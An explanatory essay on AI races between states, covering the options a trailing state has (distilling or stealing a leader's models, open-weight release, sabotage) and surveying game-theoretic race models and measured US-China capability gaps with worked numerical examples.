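# What a trailing AI state can do instead of racing recklessly: copying, open release, theft and sabotage

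## The options of a state that is losing an AI race

An AI race is a contest between states, or between companies based in different states, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The usual current example is the United States and China. American companies have the strongest AI models, and Chinese companies trail them by some months. The leader is the state, or its companies, with the most capable AI, and the laggard is the state that trails it.

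Scholars disagree about how much the winner of an AI race would gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the view that the first state to build AI far more capable than people could gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival. It also reports doubts, including the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures would preserve nuclear deterrence even against such a system. A government that believes the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and expects to come second, has a reason to hurry. It can cut tests and drop safeguards, accepting a real chance of disaster for a small chance of winning.

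Formal models of AI races often give the trailing state only two choices, racing or pausing. A real trailing state can also copy the leader's AI systems, steal them, release its own openly, or attack the leader's projects.

### Gambling for resurrection

The case for expecting a losing state to be reckless comes from the study of war. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse foreign intervention as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another that cannot fully check its conduct. Citizens want their ruler to fight only the wars that serve them, but he knows more than they do about how a war is likely to go. They can respond by removing him if he loses. That threat makes him careful before a war, but once a war is going badly, it gives him a reason to fight on even when his citizens would be better off if he stopped. He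 will lose office unless the war turns, so further losses do him little more harm, while a late victory would save him. This is called gambling for resurrection, which means choosing a risky course with poor average results because the safe course probably leads to defeat and the worst outcomes are little worse for the chooser than defeat.

Suppose a president is losing a war. He can sign a peace in which his country loses 20 units, after which the voters will remove him, or he can order a last offensive. The offensive has a one in five chance of succeeding, in which case the country loses nothing more and he stays in office. If it fails, the country loses 60 and he is removed. The country's average loss from the offensive is 48 (four fifths of 60), far worse than the loss from peace. But if staying in office is worth 1 to the president and removal is worth 0, then peace is worth 0 to him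 and the offensive 0.2, so he attacks. He would still attack if failure meant a loss of 600 instead of 60, because he would be out of office either way.

Either of two changes to the case would stop him from attacking. The first is a chance that voters would forgive the peace. If he kept office with probability 0.3 after signing, signing would be better than attacking. The equivalent in an AI race is the runner-up value, which is how much finishing second is worth to the trailing state, from 0 (as bad as total defeat) to 1 (as good as winning). The second change is a risk that failure brings something worse than removal from office. If every failed offensive led to his execution, scored at −1, attacking would be worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 to him.

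Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, derive similar behaviour without any hidden information. Rulers in their model care only about office, scored at 1 and 0 as above, and each needs the support of more than half of a group of backers. The better the outcome of the conflict, the likelier each backer is to stay loyal. With many backers, a ruler's chance of survival follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near total defeat, climbs steeply in the middle and flattens again near victory. The same ruler, with no taste for danger, therefore prefers a gamble to getting its average result for certain when he is behind, and prefers the certain result when he is ahead. Their historical case is Germany in the winter of 1916–17, when its leaders launched unrestricted submarine warfare knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war.

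In their model, once one side has chosen a gamble, the other can increase the risk but not reduce it. Much the same is true of AI, where a leader that takes every precaution would still be exposed to an accident in the laggard's laboratory.

Other features of the president's case fit an AI race less well. The president's losses are limited because the country bears most of the harm. A state that gambles with AI bears more of its own losses, and the worst of them may be much worse than defeat. Rendall and colleagues count loss of human control over AI among the dangers of a race, and it could threaten human survival, including that of the people whose state took the risk. A government that believes this resembles the president who faces execution, while one that dismisses it, or that expects a dominant rival to destroy its regime anyway, resembles the president who faces only removal. Rendall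 and colleagues think governments will probably dismiss the danger, since policymakers have no experience of superintelligent AI and tend to regard it as science fiction.

A further difficulty is that even a truly desperate ruler wants the gamble most likely to succeed. The president in the example would abandon his offensive for a blockade that offered him one chance in three of keeping office. To predict that a losing state will develop AI recklessly, one has to compare that course with its other options.

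### The reckless course and the four alternatives

Reckless development means speeding up AI development by accepting a higher chance of catastrophe, for example by cutting tests and safeguards. A state that instead builds more data centres or hires more researchers may move faster without adding much danger per system. If the leader responds to a reckless rival by cutting its own tests and safeguards, the result is what Rendall and colleagues call a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation.

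Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The laggard's engineers send the leader's model many questions and tasks, collect the answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. This copies the stronger model's behaviour using only the answers it would return to any customer. The engineers need chips for the training and access to the stronger model.

A trailing state could steal the weights of the leader's model, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The state could obtain them by hacking or through insiders. Unlike distillation, which requires querying the model, theft can in principle work on a model that the leader has never released.

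Both methods raise the laggard's own capability, as reckless development does, but they draw on work the leader has already done. They suit fast-following, a strategy of staying close behind the leader by reproducing what it has shown to work. Copying alone brings the laggard at most level with the system it copied, and the leader will usually have moved on by then. This is a serious drawback for a state that thinks only the winner counts, but a minor one for a state that would settle for a close second place.

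An open-weight release makes the leader's advantage worth less without changing either state's capability. The trailing state publishes its model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The leader then has less to sell and less to withhold, because customers and governments can run a nearly equal model on their own machines. The release cannot be undone, and it makes the model available to everyone, including people the trailing state may later wish did not have it.

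A trailing state can try to slow the leader through sabotage, which means damaging or delaying a rival's AI project by cyber, covert or military means. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could be sure of stopping a rival's programme this way. They find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and striking data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state. They do not rule sabotage out, because a government might risk even nuclear war if it saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage.

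A trailing state can try several of these options at once. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models actors who are shut out of a restricted AI model and look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through intermediaries or waiting for a comparable foreign release. In the model, each route has a constant chance of success per unit of time, and the actor needs only one to succeed. If the routes are independent, their rates add. Suppose distillation alone would take two years on average and theft alone three. Their rates are one half and one third per year, which add to five sixths, so a state that tries both can expect to wait about 1.2 years. Adding even a poor route therefore always shortens the expected wait.

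The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the routes are independent, and Commey notes that the formula rules out shocks common to several of them. A leader that secured its servers and cut off foreign customers in the same month would make both theft and distillation harder. Some options also interfere with each other. A trailing state that relies on copying needs the leader to have models worth copying, and attacking the leader's data centres would probably end the trailing state's access to the models running there. Distillation and open release are more compatible, since a company can openly release a model that it improved by copying.

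A trailing state can copy, release models openly, steal or sabotage while also developing AI recklessly. But copying saves time that it would otherwise have to gain by cutting corners, and reducing the value of the lead makes second place easier to accept.

### How far behind the laggard is

A trailing state is more tempted to take a risky gamble the worse the safe course looks, and that depends partly on how far behind it is. Most published measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. The strongest open models are currently Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, so the lag of open models roughly indicates China's lag.

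Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, still below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model five months older.

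The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same gap can thus look like four, six or eight months, depending on how one converts points into time.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the lag in cyber capabilities separately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography, on which GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On a 32-step attack that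 would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. CAISI, AISI's American government counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but found it well short of the strongest closed American models.

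Later figures are somewhat higher. A summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. A test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly gave about 7 months in September. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. These figures come from different tests than the spring and summer ones, so they do not establish that the gap widened, but they suggest that four months is at the low end. The gap could still grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months and lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese companies.

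China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a much smaller performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Gaps of that size can come from rankings in which users compare two models' answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites one such result from Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese model scored 1,464, a difference of about 2.7 percent. The zero point on such a scale is arbitrary, so the percentage means little. On the usual reading of such ratings, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model in about 56 out of 100 comparisons. That is a real but modest lead on the questions users happen to ask, and it is weak evidence about the hardest tasks.

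The estimates in months also leave things out, most importantly unreleased models. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and it notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics that has no score. If American companies used their best models internally for three months before release, and Chinese companies published theirs at once, a measured lag of six months would be a true lag of nine. Chinese companies may hold models back too, which would reduce the true lag. Epoch AI also suspects that open models look better on public benchmarks than they are, because their developers tune them more heavily to those tests.

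A lag in model quality also doesn't show how much work each side can get out of its models. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Even if two states had equally good models, one that could run 16 times as many copies would be far ahead.

How much a lag of some months matters to the trailing state is harder to settle. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and found no one with a clear answer. The trailing state has the same problem in judging how far behind is too far. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Not racing would make little sense for a government convinced that a six-month lag meant permanent defeat. If AI improves steadily and the trailing state keeps copying, a six-month lag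 is a commercial handicap. But if some future system could speed up its own development so much that nobody could catch up afterwards, six months would be too late. The leader might also keep that system inside its laboratories for those months, where no public benchmark would measure it.

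## Race models in which the laggard can only race or pause

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of how a trailing competitor behaves in a race to build dangerous AI. In several of them, the laggard takes risks that the leader would refuse. Its choice depends on how far behind it is, what second place is worth, how bad a catastrophe would be, and what it expects the leader to do. But in these models the laggard can choose only how fast or how carefully to develop its own system.

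### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first formal model of an AI race in which competitors cut safety to get ahead, and later authors still build on it. In the model, several teams compete to create the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a randomly assigned capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

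Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success, called the runner-up value, is 1 minus the team's enmity. Enmity runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities can fall anywhere from 0 to 2. If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. A team with capability 0.5 accepts a 75 percent chance of disaster if it wins, while a team with capability 1.5 accepts 25 percent. The weaker team is more reckless, like a losing ruler who gambles for resurrection, but it still loses, because the more capable team always has the higher score in equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its choice alone. The winner therefore takes the greatest risks only when both teams are weak.

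If both teams know both capabilities, the leader takes risks because the laggard is willing to gamble. To overtake, the laggard must set its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap in capability. Say the gap is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and the leader's safety level is 0.4. The laggard could win only with a safety level just under 0.2, which would make trying worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − 0.5) × 0.4, or 0.2, so the laggard has no reason to try. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would overtake it. The leader therefore stays at 0.4 and accepts a 60 percent risk of disaster to stay ahead. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the leader is safer when its lead is longer or the laggard minds losing less.

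Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities up to 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if each team knows every team's capability. By that reasoning, published measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models could make a race more dangerous.

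### The leader pauses and the laggard races

In that first model a disaster is never worse than total defeat. A government that expected uncontrolled AI to kill its own population would disagree. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, allow catastrophe to be far worse than losing. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and four quantities determine what they do:

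- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's overall advantage, combining factors such as computing power, research progress and wealth. At 0 the two states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely receives 1 − W, which is the runner-up value.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is the harm each state suffers in a catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1. Both states suffer it, whoever is responsible.
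- Technological uncertainty, σ, represents doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is small, even a small gap decides the race.

If both states make the same choice, the leader's probability of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and the laggard's is 1 − P. The two always add up to 1, so σ really measures how much luck matters between the two states. The formula leaves no room for the possibility that nobody succeeds. "Pausing" is also milder than it sounds. A state that pauses puts safety first, but it can still win.

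In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. They base that figure on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also gives the state the equivalent of 0.15 more capability against a rival that pauses. No survey supports this number, which follows from the assumption that each point of safety given up adds one point of speed.

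With a gap of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both states pause. If it races while the leader pauses, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and the laggard's chance rises to 38 percent. Its AI would be safe only 85 percent of the time, so it would have a 32 percent chance of a safe win and a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

Whether racing is better than pausing depends on W and C. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2), racing is worth 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or about 0.21, and pausing is worth 0.12, so the laggard races. It would pause only if C exceeded 3.56.

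Even when the leader knows that the laggard is racing, it prefers to pause whenever C is above 1.35. Joining the race would raise its own chance of winning from 62 to 88 percent, but it would also raise the total risk of catastrophe from 6 to 15 percent. When C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

They name three other "worlds". In "Preemption" both states race, which happens here when C is below 1.35. In "Safe Harmony" both pause, which happens here when C is above 3.56. In "Trust", which arises when the states are closer together, each would race or pause depending on which it expected the other to do. With no gap, this happens when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9.

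Changing one number at a time in the same formulas shows what makes the laggard race alone:

| Case | Laggard's chance of winning if it pauses, or races, while the leader pauses | Both race | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 0.2, uncertainty 0.1, W = 1 | 12% or 38% | C below 1.35 | C from 1.35 to 3.56 | C above 3.56 |
| Second place worth half a win (W = 0.5) | 12% or 38% | C below 0.18 | C from 0.18 to 1.28 | C above 1.28 |
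| Uncertainty doubled to 0.2 | 27% or 44% | C below 0.70 | C from 0.70 to 1.57 | C above 1.57 |
| Gap doubled to 0.4 | 2% or 8% | never | C below 4.09 | C above 4.09 |

The laggard's choice depends heavily on how much second place is worth. If it is worth half as much as winning, the laggard stops racing at about a third of the catastrophe severity it would otherwise tolerate. If it is worth more than about 0.78 times as much as winning, the laggard pauses even when it considers a catastrophe no worse than total defeat.

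A laggard that is further behind tolerates a worse catastrophe, but it also gains less by racing. With C = 2 and W = 1, racing improves its position by about 0.09 when the gap is 0.2, but by only 0.02 when the gap is 0.4. It still races, because the model includes no cost of racing and no better option. In this model, the states willing to risk the worst catastrophe are therefore also the ones that a modest alternative could most easily persuade not to race.

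All of this assumes that the leader pauses. If the leader races, the laggard in the first row also races unless C exceeds about 16. Pausing would reduce the total risk of catastrophe only from 15 percent to 14.6 percent, because the leader would almost certainly win anyway and would be taking the same risk.

### A catastrophe that everyone shares

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops this last point into a general argument that the size of a catastrophe may not deter anyone. Two equally advanced states can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π its AI is safe and produces a benefit V, of which the second state receives a share S. Otherwise both states suffer a loss D. The expected payoffs are:

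First state: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second state: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to go first if doing so has the larger payoff. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the difference between them is (1 − 2S)πV − I. A worse catastrophe therefore lowers both payoffs equally and doesn't change the state's choice.

Suppose the AI is safe with probability 0.8. A safe AI gives the first state a benefit of 4 and the second state nothing (S = 0). Deployment subtracts 1 from the first state's payoff, and a catastrophe subtracts 20 from both states' payoffs. Going first is then worth 3.2 − 4 − 1 = −1.8 and coming second is worth −4, so going first is better by 2.2. If a catastrophe subtracted 40 instead, the payoffs would be −5.8 and −8, and the difference would still be 2.2.

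Tan calls the conditions under which states deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In the example with a catastrophe cost of 20, the region covers benefits from 1.25 to 6.25. Doubling that cost extends it to 11.25, because states are still tempted to go first at 1.25 but need a much larger benefit for going first to be worthwhile in its own right. Tan concludes that even a serious AI accident would probably not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

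The result depends on second place being worth almost nothing. The catastrophe cancels out, whatever share the second state gets, but that share decides whether going first is still attractive. If the second state received 40 percent of the benefit in the example, going first would be worse than coming second by 0.36. If the states split the benefit equally, neither would have a reason to go first, however large the benefit was. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the gains from AGI.

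The argument also assumes that if one state holds back, the other deploys immediately. If holding back meant that nobody deployed yet, it would be worth 0 instead of −4, and a state that expected to lose 1.8 by deploying would wait. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could lead a leader to wait by showing that its rival cannot yet deploy. But Tan also argues that a laggard that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. The equations do not model this danger, because they treat the two states as equally advanced.

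The assumption that both states' AI would be equally safe is a poor fit for a laggard that has cut its tests to get ahead. Tan considers a state that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. The catastrophe then no longer cancels out and gives that state an extra reason to go first. For a reckless laggard, the same formula gives the opposite result. If its AI would be safe with probability 0.7 and the leader's with probability 0.8, going first brings benefits of 0.7 × 4 − 1 = 1.8, but the added risk of catastrophe subtracts 20 × 0.1 = 2. The laggard would be slightly better off coming second, and a worse catastrophe would strengthen that preference. Tan's argument is therefore much weaker for a laggard that knows it is being reckless than for one that thinks it is as careful as the leader.

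### Racing to catch up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies each develop AI at a speed between 0 and 1, which they can change as they go, while safety research advances at a constant, slower speed. Once the more capable company's AI has moved beyond what safety research can handle, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

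Companies cannot sustain a permanent slowdown when the risk is low relative to the profit from advancing. At intermediate levels of risk, either constant racing or a permanent slowdown is possible, depending on what each company expects of the other. When the risk is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and companies can sustain a permanent slowdown.

In the cooperative pattern, called pacing, a company that is behind always races at full speed until it catches up. The leader may wait for it, provided safety research is not too far behind. In one example, safety research moves at speed 0.5, the leader starts at a capability of 0.20, level with safety research, and the follower starts at 0.10. The leader slows to 0.5 while the follower races at 1. The follower catches up at 0.30, and both then advance at the speed of safety research, with no risk of disaster.

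The leader slows only because it expects the follower to slow down too once they are level. If the follower were to race forever, a temporary slowdown would earn the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. The follower has good reason to hurry, because its profits grow with its capability and a longer wait would make cooperation less attractive to the leader.

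Risk in the model depends only on the most capable system, so a laggard adds none while it is behind. Racing in this sense is therefore different from reckless development. A real laggard may be more dangerous, because a state that skipped its safety tests could lose control of a model that a more careful leader had operated safely months earlier.

Hidden progress makes cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which a company's new models stay internal, hidden from its rival, for a fixed time before deployment. A company that breaks the pacing arrangement can use that time to build a lead before its rival responds. Regardless of the delay, cooperation fails at low risk and survives at high enough risk. At intermediate levels of risk, it survives only if the delay is short enough. In this version, internal models bring no profit or danger until they are deployed. If a leader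 could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, secrecy would presumably be an even bigger problem for a laggard deciding whether to show restraint.

*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that a company that stops can never restart. If each company can immediately see when the other stops, both stop at some point as long as the risk eventually outweighs the gain from continuing. They may race until disaster if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind of company that never stops. Better monitoring does not always help, because it can encourage a company to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

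### The assumptions that other options would break

Economists have modelled imitation and sabotage in other contests, but in these AI race models the laggard can choose neither. Adding these options would change more than the laggard's decision.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team cannot change its capability. A laggard that used distillation or stole model weights could raise its capability without lowering its safety level, but the leader would then have to take more risk to stay ahead. In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, copying that halved the gap would reduce the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.2. An open-weight release might have the opposite effect if it reduced enmity by making second place more acceptable. Halving enmity while the gap stayed at 0.2 would raise the leader's safety level to 0.8.

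Roussel and colleagues assume that extra speed always reduces safety. If copying closed 0.15 of the gap in their model, the laggard would have the same 38 percent chance of winning as it does by racing, with no added risk of catastrophe. Here too, the leader might react badly. With a gap of only 0.05, it would respond to a racing laggard by racing itself unless C exceeded about 6.4, compared with 1.35 before. Roussel and colleagues suggest several extensions to their model, including a third option of continuing with more attention to safety, but none lets a state copy or attack its rival.

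Sabotage would undermine Tan's assumption that a state that holds back cannot stop its rival from deploying. A state able to delay its rival's project could wait without conceding the race, and the harm from a catastrophe would again affect its decision. The proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on this ability, since states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Copying and open release would weaken a different assumption, that the second state gets almost nothing.

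Copying and open release would violate two assumptions of Fudenberg and Koh's main model. Both companies have the same top speed in the model, so a follower can never gain on a leader that is racing, but copying could let the follower move faster. Each company's profits also depend only on the two companies' capabilities, but an open release could reduce the leader's profits without changing either company's capabilities. A leader could also offer to share its technology in return for restraint, which Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager have proposed as a way out of such races.

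*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to including copying. The follower in this model advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. The spread of knowledge closes about 11 percent of the capability gap each month. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind, and this spread provides 81 percent of its initial progress. The figure follows from assumptions about the follower's lag and catch-up time, which Gan takes from a published scenario; it is not a measurement. As the gap narrows, there is less to learn from the leader, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

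But Gan's follower receives the leader's knowledge at a fixed rate rather than deciding to copy it. Its government can decide whether to join a pause agreement, whether to break it secretly, and whether to restart development if it catches the leader cheating, but none of these choices changes that rate. A real laggard could try to raise it by querying the leader's models more heavily or stealing their weights. If most of its progress came from the leader, as in Gan's example, a modest increase in copying could speed it up more than a large cut in its own safety testing.

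## A worked comparison once the laggard can copy, release, steal or sabotage

Economists have long studied contests such as patent races, competition for promotion and sports matches. In some of their models, a competitor who is behind can, besides working faster, bet on a riskier project, imitate the leader or damage the leader's work. No single model includes every option a trailing AI state has, but each helps to explain when one of those options is worthwhile.

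### When a competitor who is behind gambles

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) models two competitors who are identical except that one starts ahead. Each pays a running cost while it stays in the race, and a competitor that quits cannot return. Each can advance at a steady speed of 1 or choose a risky move with an average speed of 1 + π and random swings of size σ. Only the competitor who is ahead can win, which may happen at any moment, and the winner takes the whole prize.

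The follower in this model takes the risky move for as long as it stays in the race, no matter how poor the average return. It quits if it falls too far behind. Until then, it keeps paying the running cost only because a lucky run could put it ahead. Without that chance, it would quit as soon as it fell even slightly behind. It stays in longer when the prize is larger and quits sooner when the gamble is worse.

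If the risky move is on average no faster than steady work, the leader works steadily. If it is much faster, both competitors choose it. If it is only somewhat faster, the leader works steadily while the race is close but gambles once the follower is about to quit, because good luck would then drive the follower out, and the leader would probably keep its lead even with bad luck.

Suppose the leader wins at a rate of 0.2 per year, future gains lose 5 percent of their value each year, and a year in the lead brings in twice its cost in expected prize money. With σ equal to 1, the in-between range covers risky moves up to 17 percent faster than steady work. Cutting safety tests might well speed up AI development by that much, so a competitor with a comfortable lead could be tempted too.

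In Liu's model, a failed gamble only sets back the competitor who took it, and that competitor can then quit without losing anything more. The finding that a follower gambles however bad the odds therefore applies only to a state that ignores the risk of catastrophe or considers catastrophe no worse than losing.

In other models, too, trailing competitors take more risk, but the models differ on what happens far behind the leader. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives sufficient conditions for the leader to choose a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. In Cabral and Anderson (2004), *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, nobody can quit the race, and gambles change the spread of results but not the average. Patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a follower tends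 to prefer a risky research path to a safer one that needs the same effort on average.

The possibility of quitting explains much of the difference between Liu's result and Cabral and Anderson's. A state can hardly leave an AI race the way a company leaves a patent race, but it can give up on reaching the frontier and live on copied or purchased systems. If the state finds that tolerable, the most reckless laggard may be one that is still fairly close behind. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* supports this view. In its model of states racing to use a dangerous military technology, states compete less when they discover they are far apart and cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that laboratory subjects also react to their position.

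### When copying helps a laggard catch up

An earlier model seems to imply that a laggard should not imitate the leader. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, two laboratories each choose between two research paths in every period. If they choose the same path, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. If they choose different paths, their results are independent. Cabral finds that the laggard wants to differ from the leader, while the leader wants to match the laggard.

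Suppose the better path succeeds 50 percent of the time and the worse path 48 percent. If the laggard takes the worse path while the leader takes the better one, the laggard gains a step with probability 0.24 and loses one with probability 0.26. On average it falls further behind, but it has a chance to catch up that it would not have on the leader's path. In equilibrium, both laboratories choose between the paths at random, and the laggard picks the worse path more often than the leader does.

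This holds only under fairly narrow conditions. In the main version, the leader must be far ahead and the paths must be almost equally good. If one path is much better, both laboratories take it. There are also only two competitors, who choose at the same time.

The last condition matters most for AI, because an imitator in this model shares the leader's failures as well as its successes. A state that distils or steals a finished model copies only what has already worked. Cabral suspects, but does not prove, that a laggard would have a better chance of closing the gap if it could see the leader's choice first. The leader also wants to match the laggard, and open release makes this easier by letting the leader adopt any new idea in the laggard's model and so cancel out a lucky breakthrough.

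Copying also changes how the leader's investment affects the follower. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, ask whether additional effort by the leader makes the follower's effort less effective (suppression) or more effective (empowerment). In a research race, strong patents produce suppression because the leader's discoveries belong to the leader alone. Where patents are weak and rivals can easily imitate, reverse-engineer or hire away staff, the same discoveries help the follower. Cycling also involves empowerment, since the rider in front reduces air resistance for the one behind.

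In their model, the leader invests x, the laggard invests y, and the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1/2 + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy)

Here c is the return on the first unit of effort, b determines how fast returns fall, and a is positive for suppression and negative for empowerment. Take c = 1 and b = 0.5, and suppose the leader invests 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. Another 0.01 of effort by the laggard would raise its chance of winning by 0.8 percentage points. If the leader then raises its investment to 0.6, that gain falls to 0.68 points when a is 1, but rises to 0.92 points when a is −1.

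Competitors who expect this adjust their effort. If effort costs 0.8 per unit, two equal competitors each invest 0.28 when a is 1, 0.20 when a is 0, and 0.17 when a is −1. A lead is worth less to its holder when it also helps the rival, so copying could slow the leader as well as speed up the laggard. Very strong suppression also reduces effort, because the competitors then choose their effort at random. Uncertainty about a rival's costs lowers average effort under suppression and raises it under empowerment.

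Sorokin and Matros warn that their model is static and combines many influences in the single number a. The model also leaves out catastrophe, so it cannot show whether a leader that invests less would be more careful or would cut safety to save money. It does suggest that a leader can move the race from empowerment towards suppression by closing off its models and securing its weights, and that the leader then gets more for itself from each new advance.

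A competitor that can learn from another's move also has a reason to wait. *Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2015) models two firms that can each switch from one market to another under uncertain conditions. The same equilibrium can include both rushing to move first and waiting for the other firm to do so. Similarly, a laggard that expects to copy the next advance cheaply is better off letting the leader pay to develop it.

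### When sabotage is worth the cost

Sabotage is most attractive when there are few competitors. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, attributes this to the way weakening one rival helps all the others. *Sabotage in Contests*, a literature review by Amegashie (2013), explains that each competitor's share of the benefit shrinks as their number grows. Suppose an attack takes 30 percentage points off a leader's chance of winning. If the leader has one rival, that rival gains all 30. If the leader has three equally good rivals, each gains 10, but the attacker bears all the expense and risk. A race between the United States and China is close to the two-player case, at least if one counts states rather than the companies inside them.

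Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, another survey, set out the calculation that a saboteur faces. It should keep adding sabotage until

(increase in the chance of winning) × (value of winning − value of losing) = cost of that additional sabotage

The prize spread is the difference in value between winning and losing, so if winning is worth 1, the spread is 1 minus the runner-up value. Edward Lazear, one of the first economists to model sabotage in contests, proposed narrowing the spread to reduce sabotage. A narrower spread also makes people work less hard. The policy can fail under special assumptions about costs, in which sabotage does not depend on the spread.

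Strong competitors tend to attract the most sabotage. With three or more players, this is because the strongest is the greatest threat to each of the others. A two-player contest needs further assumptions to produce the same result. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Deutscher and colleagues in which the better player gets more out of honest effort, and effort and sabotage are substitutes, so the weaker player works less and sabotages more.

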